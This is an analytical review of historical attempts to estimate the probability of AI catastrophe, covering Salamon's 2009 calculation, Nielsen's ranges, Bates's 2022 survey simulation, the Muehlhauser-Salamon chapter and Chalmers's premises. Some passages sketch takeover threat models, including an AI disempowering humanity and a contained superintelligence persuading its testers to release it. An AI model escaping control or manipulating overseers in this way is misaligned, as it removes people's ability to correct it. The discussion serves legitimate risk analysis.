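Two years after the talk, participants at a "Rationality Minicamp" spent an evening on the same problem and chose a different intervention, persuading AI researchers to care about safety. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, written by one of the participants, describes the resulting model. It assumes that a single researcher, drawn at random from all AI researchers, has the key insight that leads to AI, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Reducing the risk therefore means persuading as many researchers as possible before the insight occurs. The participants thought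 that a hundred good papers in the right journals would achieve much of this.

The reduction in risk per dollar is

A × R / (100 × C)

where A is the risk from AI, R is the fraction of researchers whom a hundred papers would convince, and C is the cost of a paper. The participants put A at 10% and R at 30%. For C they took $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year. A hundred papers therefore cost $10 million and lower the risk by three percentage points, which is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar.

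The writer then multiplied 3 × 10⁻⁹ by 7 billion people and got "a little over two expected lives saved per dollar", but the correct product is 21. The error weakened the writer's own case, since the papers look better than Salamon's 8 lives per dollar only with the correct figure. The writer also judged that only a further thousandfold penalty would stop this from being an extraordinarily good deal, and could not find one. At 21 lives per dollar, the penalty would have to be ten-thousandfold to bring the price to the same level, a little under $500 a life.

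The definition of A was also loose. The writer introduced it as the probability that someone creates an AI, then set it to 10% as the "current AI risk". One reader pointed out that the formula works only if A is the probability of an AI that would wipe out humanity without precautions and would spare it with them. Salamon's first two figures give a probability of 64% for something close to that, over six times the writer's 10%.

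Yudkowsky, who had not been at the meeting, disputed the assumption that concern is enough. He argued that becoming worried does not enable a researcher who would have built a dangerous AI to build a safe one, which might need quite different designs and be too hard for that person. In many cases, the most one could hope for is that the researcher gives up, and then the next in line builds the dangerous AI instead. He compared this to dealing through a pack of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

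In the model, converting 30% of researchers removes 30% of the risk. But if converted researchers merely drop out, as the objection holds, the draws continue until an unconverted researcher is drawn, which takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, draws on average. The catastrophe then comes a little later but is just as likely, unless other people use the delay to solve the harder problem.

Another commenter objected to the random draw, arguing that competing companies and armies will trade safety for speed, so reckless projects are more likely to finish first than careful ones. The same commenter warned that such assumptions also make other strategies look more promising than they are, including a small team trying to build safe AI by itself. That was the Institute's plan, so the criticism also applies to Salamon's 30%.

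The writer replied that the participants had discussed all this that evening, and agreed that the model overestimates the benefit, but not by orders of magnitude. For the writer, taking safety seriously meant handing the project over to experts on safe AI, whose research was not being held up by a lack of money. This answers part of Yudkowsky's point, but it requires that such experts exist and have something that works, a condition the formula leaves out. A reader who reviewed the comments thought the considerations raised there could lower the estimate at least a hundredfold. Reducing the corrected figure a hundredfold leaves about one life for every $5.

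Salamon was on the Singularity Institute's staff and presented her calculation at the Institute's own event. The minicamp model had less authority. According to a clarification in the comments, a couple of participants drafted it, the minicamp did not teach it, and the Institute did not advocate it.

### The dispute over "8 lives per dollar"

People kept repeating Salamon's estimate of lives saved per dollar without the context of her talk. When someone mentioned it in the discussion of the 2011 appeal, Peter Wildeford called 8 lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and promised to donate to the Institute if it was true. Another commenter thought that a rough calculation that produces such a number is probably wrong, an argument that the funder Holden Karnofsky developed at length.

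In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic who had earlier broken the Institute's case into a list of premises, published a page of numbers about the Institute, by then renamed MIRI. Kruel credited Salamon with the claim "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". People then argued over whether he had quoted her fairly.

Kruel's arithmetic was right, since 800 lives per $100 is 8 lives per dollar, but Kruel added the words "donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Salamon had spoken of "funding", and one of MIRI's defenders argued that the talk had estimated the value of a good outcome from AI in general, to which MIRI's research was only one path. The $61 million figure supports the defender. Kruel's reading was still understandable. Salamon worked for the Institute, and the New Atlantis reporter concluded from the talk that people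 should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. The LessWrong user, who was sympathetic enough to adopt the figures, had understood the talk the same way.

The defender also complained that Kruel had left out Salamon's disclaimers and that Salamon had since retracted the estimate. She had presented the calculation as worth writing down even if it was inaccurate, and had immediately told the audience not to rely on it. But the remark about robustness that followed considerably weakened that warning. The retraction came during the argument over Kruel's page, so Kruel could not have reported it.

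Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time, thought Kruel had removed important context, and quoted the disclaimer to show it. But he also quoted the claim of robustness and disagreed with it outright. When a critic asked whether this was now MIRI's official view, Muehlhauser answered that on research questions there were only individual opinions.

Salamon then joined the discussion and agreed with Muehlhauser. The issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was lower, "though still high", but she did not say by how much. She also withdrew the claim of robustness, writing, "I would not say that a particular calculation is robust." She did not retract any of the four probabilities, and it is unclear from her comment whether she had changed her mind about the danger from AI or only about how much money could do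 to reduce it.

One critic was unmoved by any discussion of context and called the calculation "a travesty of a Fermi estimate". (A Fermi estimate is a rough answer reached by multiplying several approximate quantities, as when a physicist estimates the number of piano tuners in Chicago.) The critic objected to the process more than the exact numbers, saying that Salamon had made up figures and multiplied them to get a result that suited her employer. The comparison with Fermi is useful because his method relies on knowing something about each quantity. The population of Chicago is on record, and a piano tuner can say how long a piano takes. Salamon could look up the 7 billion, but she had nobody to ask about the chance that current work makes the difference.

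## Michael Nielsen's range of reasonable estimates

Salamon's critics complained that nobody could check her probabilities. In the blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (12 January 2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen looked for a range instead of exact probabilities, asking how low and how high an estimate a reasonable person could defend. Some intelligent people had told him with certainty that the Singularity was "complete tosh", and others that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. Calling it nonsense amounts to giving it a very low probability, and Nielsen wanted to know whether that could be justified.

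He took three events from a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge:

- **A:** Within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, which quickly leads to computers far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** This transforms the world so much that it becomes "utterly unrecognizable". C is the Singularity.

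The probability of the Singularity is then

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

This is a shortened form of the chain rule. The full rule has p(C|A and B) in place of p(C|B), but B cannot happen without A, so the two are equal. The 100-year limit applies to the Singularity too, so if an AI arrives in year 99 and needs five years to improve itself, the Singularity comes too late to count.

Nielsen gave each factor a lowest and a highest reasonable value, and then a narrower range for people with moderate views.

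| Factor | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Product | 0.2% to 72.9% | 1.2% to 51.2% |

Nielsen rounded the moderate range to between 1% and 50%. He was most struck by the 0.2% figure, because it meant that even someone as sceptical as possible about all three events would have to give the Singularity one chance in 500.

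Nielsen defended the bounds by arguing that people need knowledge to justify an extreme probability. Someone who gave A only 1% would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do, which Nielsen believed nobody had. Someone who gave it 99% would have to rule out unknown obstacles and a collapse of civilisation in the next hundred years. Without such knowledge, he thought, an extreme figure is probably overconfident. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

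One reader worried that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any "tea-cups in the sky" that nobody has information about. Nielsen replied that we do have information about a teapot orbiting Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, and engineers control their weight tightly enough to notice a teapot on board. A very low probability is therefore reasonable when knowledge supports it.

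That answers the reader, but it does not explain why the lower limit for A should be 0.1 and not 0.01. Another reader asked whether 1 in 100 was really so outlandish. Nielsen had tried dividing A into smaller events, such as a global calamity or the end of Moore's law, and could not get far below 0.1 without an implausible step. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would cut the lowest product tenfold, to one in 5,000, while raising the upper limit to 0.99 would increase the highest product only from 73% to 80%.

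For someone who now considers A certain, the range becomes 2% to 81%. The bottom rises tenfold, while the top changes little.

### From the Singularity to a catastrophe

C is not a catastrophe. A world that superintelligent computers have transformed beyond recognition might be free of disease and poverty. A and B roughly match the first two of the usual four stages, but Nielsen's chain has nothing about the AI's goals or about whether anyone corrects it. An estimate of catastrophe by this route would need at least two more factors:

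p(catastrophe) = p(C) × p(harmful goals|C) × p(nobody corrects it in time|C and harmful goals)

One reader of the post combined the two into a single probability, that the Singularity would wipe out most life on Earth, and guessed 1% to 50%. Multiplying this by the moderate range for the Singularity gives 0.01% to 25%. If each of the two extra factors instead ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the result is about 0.05% to 33%.

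Nielsen kept the lower limit for C at 0.2 partly because he had met many sceptics who thought that a self-improving AI would take no interest in people and have no effect on them. Someone who gives C a low probability for that reason can easily count the same doubt again when considering the AI's goals. The question about goals concerns only AIs that transform the world, so the indifferent ones that leave it alone have already been excluded.

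The meaning of C also shifted during the discussion. After readers objected to "utterly unrecognizable", Nielsen regretted the phrase and wrote that C was about computers replacing humans as the most intelligent "race on Earth". On that definition C follows almost automatically from B, so the last factor should be close to 1 and the range for the Singularity becomes about 1% to 81%. The new definition is also further from describing a catastrophe, because people could stop being the most intelligent without coming to harm.

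### How uncertainty spreads through a product

Multiplying the moderate ranges gives widely varying totals, although no single range looks extreme. The highest value is four times the lowest for A and for B, and about 2.7 times the lowest for C, so the highest total is about 43 times the lowest (4 × 4 × 2.7). In the wider set of ranges, the ratios are 9, 9 and 4.5, and the highest total is over 360 times the lowest. Each further stage with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the ratio between the highest and lowest totals by four. One reader objected that the result then depends on how many steps an author chooses to list, a separate problem that later writers argued about at length.

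The ends of the range are less typical than the middle, because a person reaches them only by being as sceptical as possible, or as confident as possible, about everything. Suppose someone cannot decide between the low and the high moderate value for each factor, thinks the two equally likely to be right, and sees no connection between the factors. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| A | B, given A | C, given B | Product |
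|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.2% |

The average is 13.75%, the same as the product of the midpoints (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55), so this person's uncertainty about the factors has not lowered it. But six of the eight combinations fall below the average, and half are under 5%, because a single low factor is enough to make the product small.

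The result changes if the factors are connected. Perhaps intelligence is either easy to engineer, and all three high values are right, or hard, and all three low values are right. Then only the first and last rows of the table are possible, and the average nearly doubles to 26.2%.

### Bates's simulation of 2022

The Uncertain Future had already let users enter curves instead of single numbers. In 2022 Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, did something similar for the later stages in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of an AI catastrophe, if AGI is built, at 15%. The Fund had said that 3% would be low enough to change its direction.

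While preparing the contest entry, Bates found that few people put numbers on anything between the arrival of AI and the final catastrophe (posting as Froolow, 2022, *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*). Bates therefore surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions adapted for the contest from a six-stage model in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Every question assumed that someone builds AGI.

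| Stage, given the stages before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
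| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The third stage is there because the contest asked only about AI that is out of control, so deliberate misuse did not count.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, Bates picked a respondent's answer at random for every stage, usually from different people, and multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, used as the headline figure, was about 1.6%.

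Many of the results are low for the reason shown in the table of eight combinations. In the essay's example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and the product stays there even if the answer at the last stage is 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that most people who estimate AI risk had overlooked this.

### Which average a decision needs

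Bates took the geometric mean of odds, which involves converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the root (the square root for two estimates, the cube root for three) and converting the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the same 5,000 simulations was 9.65%, six times the headline figure and well above the Fund's 3%. Critics of the essay argued that someone deciding what to do needs the arithmetic mean.

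Suppose, for example, that we are equally likely to live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, or a dangerous one, where it is 1 in 2. In 20,000 such cases, we would expect 1 catastrophe among the 10,000 safe worlds and 5,000 among the 10,000 dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 5,001 in 20,000, or about 25%, which is the arithmetic mean of the two risks. The geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 1, is about 1 to 100, which is a probability of about 1%.

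Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe but would mean giving up 5% of everything at stake. It is worth using if the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but not if it is 1%. Anyone who relied on the geometric mean would reject the safeguard and face a 25% chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences that hardly matter. If the risk in the safe world is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe is still 25%, but the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.01%.

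*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean in general, because if one of several models is right and we don't know which, we should average their probabilities. The post also points out that probabilities calculated from the geometric mean of odds may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric method then gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

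The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining the opinions of several forecasters. A commenter on the same post imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent buy, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. The geometric mean has also done better than the arithmetic mean on large sets of real forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling gives the same result as treating other people's opinions as evidence and updating on them by Bayes' rule.

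But Bates described the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, and for worlds the arithmetic mean is the right one. On that reading the simulation was not even needed to find it. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, and the six ordinary averages from the survey multiply to 9.74%. (The product in the table is higher because its averages are geometric means of odds, which for answers mostly above 50% tend to exceed ordinary averages.)

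Drawing the answers independently is itself a weakness. Respondents who were pessimistic about one stage tended to be pessimistic about others, and taking each answer from a different person removes that correlation. If we multiply each respondent's own six answers and then average the products, the arithmetic mean is about 17%, close to the Fund's 15%. The geometric mean is still only about 2.3%, although the same people gave an average of 23.2% when Bates asked them directly for the overall risk.

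Bates cared more about the spread of results than about the 1.6%, and did not want readers to dwell on that figure. Bates mainly advised funders to find out whether the risk is high or low, and this advice holds whichever mean is used. In the two-world example, adopting the safeguard regardless means losing 5% of everything at stake. If research first revealed which world we are in, we would adopt the safeguard only in the dangerous one, and the expected loss would halve to about 2.5%.

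However, the survey cannot show that such worlds exist. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on chance, and another because they think the problem is either trivial or hopeless and nobody yet knows which. Research could resolve the second respondent's uncertainty but not the first's, yet the simulation treats their answers as identical.

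## The institute's published case: stages without a total

Salamon gave two talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the closing talk, she presented the four probabilities that she multiplied together. In the opening talk, the day before, she made the case for the danger without any probabilities. The Singularity Institute did the same in its main publications over the next few years, dividing the case into stages and arguing for each one without ever giving an overall probability.

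### Salamon's four claims

Wood listed the four claims of the opening talk in notes posted the same day. They correspond only loosely to the usual four stages.

| Claim | Stage that it supports |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can radically transform the world | Second: a superintelligence would be very powerful |
| An intelligence explosion may be sudden | Second, and also fourth, since there may be little time to correct anything |
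| An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us | Third |
| A controlled intelligence explosion could save us | Fourth, as a reason to think that correction is possible |

For the first claim, Salamon argued that the world is almost never arranged in the best way for an agent's goals, so a smarter agent will find more to change. She said people went from stone tools to Starbucks in this way and, according to a live transcript of the talk, added that the mechanism is basically the same for any intelligence. An AI would start without hands, but it could persuade people to act for it if it controlled what they saw on a screen.

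The second claim rests on how digital minds differ from brains. The first digital mind would be hard to make, but it could then be copied, and if it could run on an ordinary computer, there might soon be billions. Researchers could alter a digital mind and test the result in minutes, while bringing up a child takes twenty years, and each improved version could help to design the next. Much of this depends on hardware. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run, a case Salamon mentioned, would not have billions of copies for a long time.

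The argument for the third claim is that a powerful AI will rearrange its surroundings, and most ways of rearranging a person are fatal. Our survival would then depend on which arrangements the AI wanted, and Salamon considered several reasons it might spare us. It might keep people as trading partners, but it could probably build better partners out of the same matter. It might ignore us as we ignore ants, but people have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. It might value human culture, but tastes depend on how a creature is built, as a dung beetle's do, and an AI could be built with almost any tastes. She concluded that practically any intelligence would destroy us unless someone had specifically designed it not to.

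That condition matters because, although the argument shows that most possible goals are dangerous, developers do not choose goals at random. They try to make a system useful, and they discard versions that behave badly. An estimate for the third stage must therefore include the probability that these efforts fail, which cannot be found by counting possible minds. Salamon's 80% in the closing talk had the same condition, since it applied to AI without safeguards.

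On the last claim, Salamon compared correcting an intelligence explosion under way to controlling an atomic bomb mid-blast. Designers would therefore have to get the AI's goals right beforehand, on the first attempt. She thought this was possible because they need only build one mind that they can predict, rather than predict every possible mind, and because an AI that already had good goals would want to keep them. If she was right, "nobody corrects it in time" mostly means that nobody designs the goals properly beforehand. An estimator who has already allowed for careful design at the third stage would double-count it by including it again at the fourth.

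None of the four claims supports the first stage. Salamon set aside Moore's law and similar trends, and said nobody knew when AI would come, who would build it or what precautions they would take. The opening talk was about what would follow if someone built AI.

### The overview chapter of 2012

In 2011 Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser began writing something they could give people to explain "all our major points in one brief article", as Muehlhauser (2011) put it in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*. They kept having to compress a whole field into a paragraph, which occasionally took several days, so they posted drafts in pieces for LessWrong readers to correct. The result was *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter in an academic anthology from Springer. The chapter was under peer review when Muehlhauser announced the finished draft, and a preprint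 was available by the end of March 2012.

Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow; and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

The first claim fills the gap in the 2009 talk. Muehlhauser and Salamon considered two main routes to AI. One was whole brain emulation, the brain copying of The Uncertain Future. They thought this was relatively predictable because it was largely an engineering problem, mostly requiring better versions of existing microscopes and simulations. The other was AI designed from scratch, and nobody knew what that would take.

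Muehlhauser and Salamon expected progress to slow if Moore's law ended, if researchers used up the easy discoveries, if society collapsed, or if people decided against building AI. Progress could speed up through better hardware, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience, the automation of science, the rewards for being first, and better algorithms. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and six years later Deep Junior did so with about a hundredth of the computing power. They also noted that speech recognition and translation had gained more from huge datasets than from faster machines or cleverer hand-written rules. Their emphasis on data still looks right, since today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of it.

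They distrusted forecasts, including their own, because experts often do little better than chance. But like the developers of The Uncertain Future, they thought people have to act on forecasts anyway, for instance when deciding whether to save for retirement. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. This implies a probability between 10% and 90%, the same range Nielsen gave for computers of human intelligence within 100 years. The chapter gives no range for any other stage.

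For the second stage, they argued that AI would have both the means and a motive to improve itself. A digital mind can use more hardware than fits inside a skull, send signals faster than neurons do, and make copies that share its goals. It would have a motive because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Salamon had illustrated this in 2009 with the example of a child, who will need sleep, education and friends whatever their future career. In the same way, an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make money would both do better if they were smarter.

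The machines would be better than people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy, so they would not need to bargain with us. Unless someone had programmed such an AI to preserve what people value, it might destroy those things, and us, without malice, as a side effect of doing something else. Programming it to do so would be hard because nobody can write down human values completely. It would be harder still if the AI were produced by artificial evolution or imitated the brain's tangled wiring, because such a program may have no clear place to put a goal.

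Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reduced the argument to two conditions in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, a chapter in the same anthology. An AI could become so much more powerful than people that we could not stop it, and if its goals also differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. The first condition combines the second stage with the fourth, because if nobody can stop an AI, nobody can correct it after its release.

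A reader who wants a total has to assign numbers to the words. If "a good chance" of superintelligence means 50%, the range of 10% to 90% for the first stage gives superintelligence a probability of 5% to 45%. The third claim is only that an uncontrolled explosion *could* destroy what we value, which is compatible with any probability above zero. The probability of catastrophe by this route could therefore be anything from just above zero to 45%, a range so wide that few of the Institute's critics would have disputed it.

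### How far the claim of disjunction reaches

The first version of the introduction, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011), addresses how the stages fit together by arguing that an intelligence explosion may have a fair probability because it can happen "through many different paths", like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. It calls such events "disjunctive" and says that people underestimate them, though the psychological evidence for this is mixed. The published chapter uses the term "convergent outcomes" instead but makes the same argument. Salamon had already made it in 2009, when she asked the audience to imagine replaying the history of life. Many details would change, but she expected eyes and ways of storing energy to appear repeatedly.

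The comparison with eyes explains the idea but is weak evidence for it. Biologists believe that eyes evolve easily because eyes have dozens of known separate origins. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once that we know of. The proposed paths to an explosion are hypothetical, and each still needs an argument that it would work.

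If they do work, having many paths makes the first stage more likely, as in the example for The Uncertain Future, where a 40% chance for brain copying and a 25% chance for other designs together gave 55%. But all the paths require that AI is possible, that civilisation lasts and that people want to continue. If there is a 60% chance that all three conditions hold, and the 55% applies only when they do, the total falls to 33%. Adding paths could never raise it above 60%. Alexander Kruel made a similar objection in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), arguing that every path presupposes explosive self-improvement.

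The five paths to AI are even less useful for judging the later stages. Having five ways to build AI does not make its goals more likely to be harmful, or show that nobody will correct them. The Institute argued separately that few possible goals are safe. One could call this argument disjunctive too, since there are many ways to get the goals wrong, but it needs its own evidence.

The correction stage does have a disjunctive structure, though the clearest statement of it came from a critic, the economist Robin Hanson (2012). His short reply, published in the same anthology as the chapter, spelled out what the chapter's solution would require. AI with a transparent design, whose goals people can set, would have to be an early and efficient kind. And either every team would have to give its AI good values, or the first successful team would have to do so and then stop all the others. As an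 invented example, suppose transparent AI has a 50% chance of coming early enough. If it does, there is a 10% chance that every team gives its AI good values and, if not, a 30% chance that the first successful team does so and stops the others. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 18.5%.

Hanson did not mean this as support for the Institute's fears. He doubted the plan was feasible and disliked the concentration of power that even attempting it would require. He also thought the worry had little to do with AI. Values have always changed from one generation to the next, and when change speeds up, older people live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. Parents respond by teaching their children, with modest success. On this view, the third stage, AI with values unlike ours, is a faster version of something humanity has survived many times.

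The LessWrong user who reposted the reply answered that we could also call a nuclear weapon our "descendant" without learning anything about how to treat it. A commenter added that children rarely have both the ability and the wish to exterminate their parents. The main disagreement is over how much an AI's values would differ from ours. If they differ no more than one human generation's values differ from the next's, harmful goals are unlikely however many paths lead to AI.

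### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the same Summit as Salamon and developed the talk into a journal article, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers wanted an argument so explicit that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
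- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

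Chalmers had two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, he pointed out that one sound argument for the premise is enough. This is another disjunction, within a single stage, and its alternatives also overlap, because both arguments fail if intelligence depends on something that people cannot reproduce mechanically. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, criticized the second argument on the grounds that even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, any beings who ask how often it does will live on a planet where it did. Chalmers then gave that argument a secondary role.

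The second premise depends on how people build AI. A computer program can nearly always be improved, so a method based on programming or machine learning should soon lead from AI to AI+. Brain emulation is different, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought emulations would help researchers find a better method, perhaps because the emulations could run on faster hardware.

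The third premise requires each generation of AI to use its extra intelligence to make a comparable improvement in the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times the starting level. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised it in one of the commentaries, and Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step. The reply keeps the argument valid, but it does not show that real gains would meet that minimum.

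Chalmers also explained why the route to AI matters for the third stage. An emulated human would probably have the same basic values as the person copied, so the risks may be smaller. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the first AGI is a designed program and a 30% chance that it is an emulation, and that a designed program would have a 60% chance of harmful goals and an emulation 20%. The probability of AGI with harmful goals is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 30%. Applying the 60% to both routes combined would give 42% instead. Including emulation raises the first stage from 40% to 70%, but it raises the product only from 24% to 30%.

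The conclusion assumes that there are no defeaters, so it is not a forecast. Under that assumption, a person who gives each premise 90% gets 0.9³, or 73%, for superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance that a defeater stops the process, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.73, or 51%. Chalmers gave no figure for the defeaters, but he thought the most likely ones were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. If they were right, government prevention, one of the more plausible defeaters, is less likely than it seems.

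Chalmers put the chance of the first stage, human-level AI, at "somewhere over one-half" before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040. In the reply he offered "seat-of-the-pants estimates" for brain emulation, guessing that it could take until the end of this century for individual cells, another century for the remaining details of the brain, and one more for bodies and surroundings. He gave no numbers for the later steps from AI to AI++.

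The argument from AI to AI++ also does not cover goals or correction, which Chalmers discussed separately. He expected disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI had the wrong values. He thought indifference would be enough, because a system that valued scientific progress and was neutral about people could not be expected to keep them alive. He took seriously Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral, which would make superintelligence benign, but he was more inclined to agree with David Hume that a perfectly rational being can want anything. On correction, he recommended testing early systems inside simulated worlds. He did not expect this to contain a superintelligence, since people must observe the system to learn anything from it, and it could use what they observe to persuade them to release it.

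The commentaries give some idea of how well explicit premises work in practice. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen of the 26 endorsed the idea of a singularity or were sympathetic to it, and about ten were sceptical. Only three of the seven firmest sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. Chalmers told those who thought other dangers deserved the attention that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. He did not need to know whether the true figure was 5% or 45% to reach that conclusion.

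## Alexander Kruel's list of premises (2010 to 2012)

Chalmers wanted sceptics to say which premise they rejected. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, tried to do this for the Institute's whole case, from the possibility of self-improving AI to the value of a donation. He was the Institute's most persistent critic on the site. He was not a programmer or computer scientist, and he was a donor to the Institute when he began asking questions.

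In 2010 Kruel asked the site's readers whether he should believe what the Institute claimed, and more than 600 comments followed. He could follow many of the arguments individually but could not judge how likely they were to be right together. He wanted to know what data the probabilities came from, and he used a German expression to call the whole structure a castle in the air. In the comments he asked for the formulas and variables, so that an outsider could check the reasoning that led people to give money.

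One commenter argued that the Institute's claims depended on long chains of reasoning, and that the product of the links' probabilities could be close to 1 only if every link was very close to 1. Ten links at 99% each give about 90%, but ten at 90% give about 35%. The commenter thought the Institute might be that sure of every link, or its reasoning might be more like a web, which holds even if a few strands break.

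Yudkowsky replied that the positive arguments were short, and that most of the length went into refuting other people's mistakes. He argued, for example, that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed and most would not be friendly. He called such claims "antipredictions". They sound bold but only rule out a small range of possibilities, like a prediction that a lottery ticket will lose.

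Another commenter answered that these were antipredictions only to someone who imagines robots as metal men, and that people who forecast very fast AI overlook Amdahl's law, which says that the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If an AI does 90% of a research project instantly, but the other 10% is experiments that take as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster.

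### Mary at the supermarket

In 2011 Kruel challenged the Institute's argument that an intelligence explosion could happen in many ways. His example in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* was the prediction that a woman called Mary will buy something at a supermarket. The prediction sounds likely when framed with "or", because she will buy something if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a new coffee machine. It sounds more doubtful when framed with "and", because Mary must have money, she must need something, and the shop must be open. Kruel added that he didn't know whether Mary was a human or a dog.

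The "or" list expands one item of the "and" list, since hunger, thirst and a broken coffee machine are all ways of needing something. More reasons to shop make that item more likely, but they don't make the shop more likely to be open. Kruel thought the Institute had described many reasons why AGI might turn out unfriendly but had said too little about the assumptions they shared: that AGI is possible and that it would improve itself explosively. Several readers called the choice between "and" and "or" a false one, since any such claim can take either form, but this does not make the shared assumptions any more likely.

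Kruel's next step was weaker. He argued that defining "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" precisely would produce many more statements, all of which had to be true, and that this would reveal a lower probability. A precise definition can expose a forgotten condition, but it can also exclude cases that the vague term covered. For example, "Mary walks to the supermarket and buys bread" is less likely than "Mary buys something" only because it is a different prediction.

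A list of conditions that must all hold can also have a high combined probability. One commenter listed four conditions, gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98%, and said the fourth was the problem the Institute was trying to solve. The probability that the first three all hold is then at least 94%, so nearly all the doubt is about the fourth.

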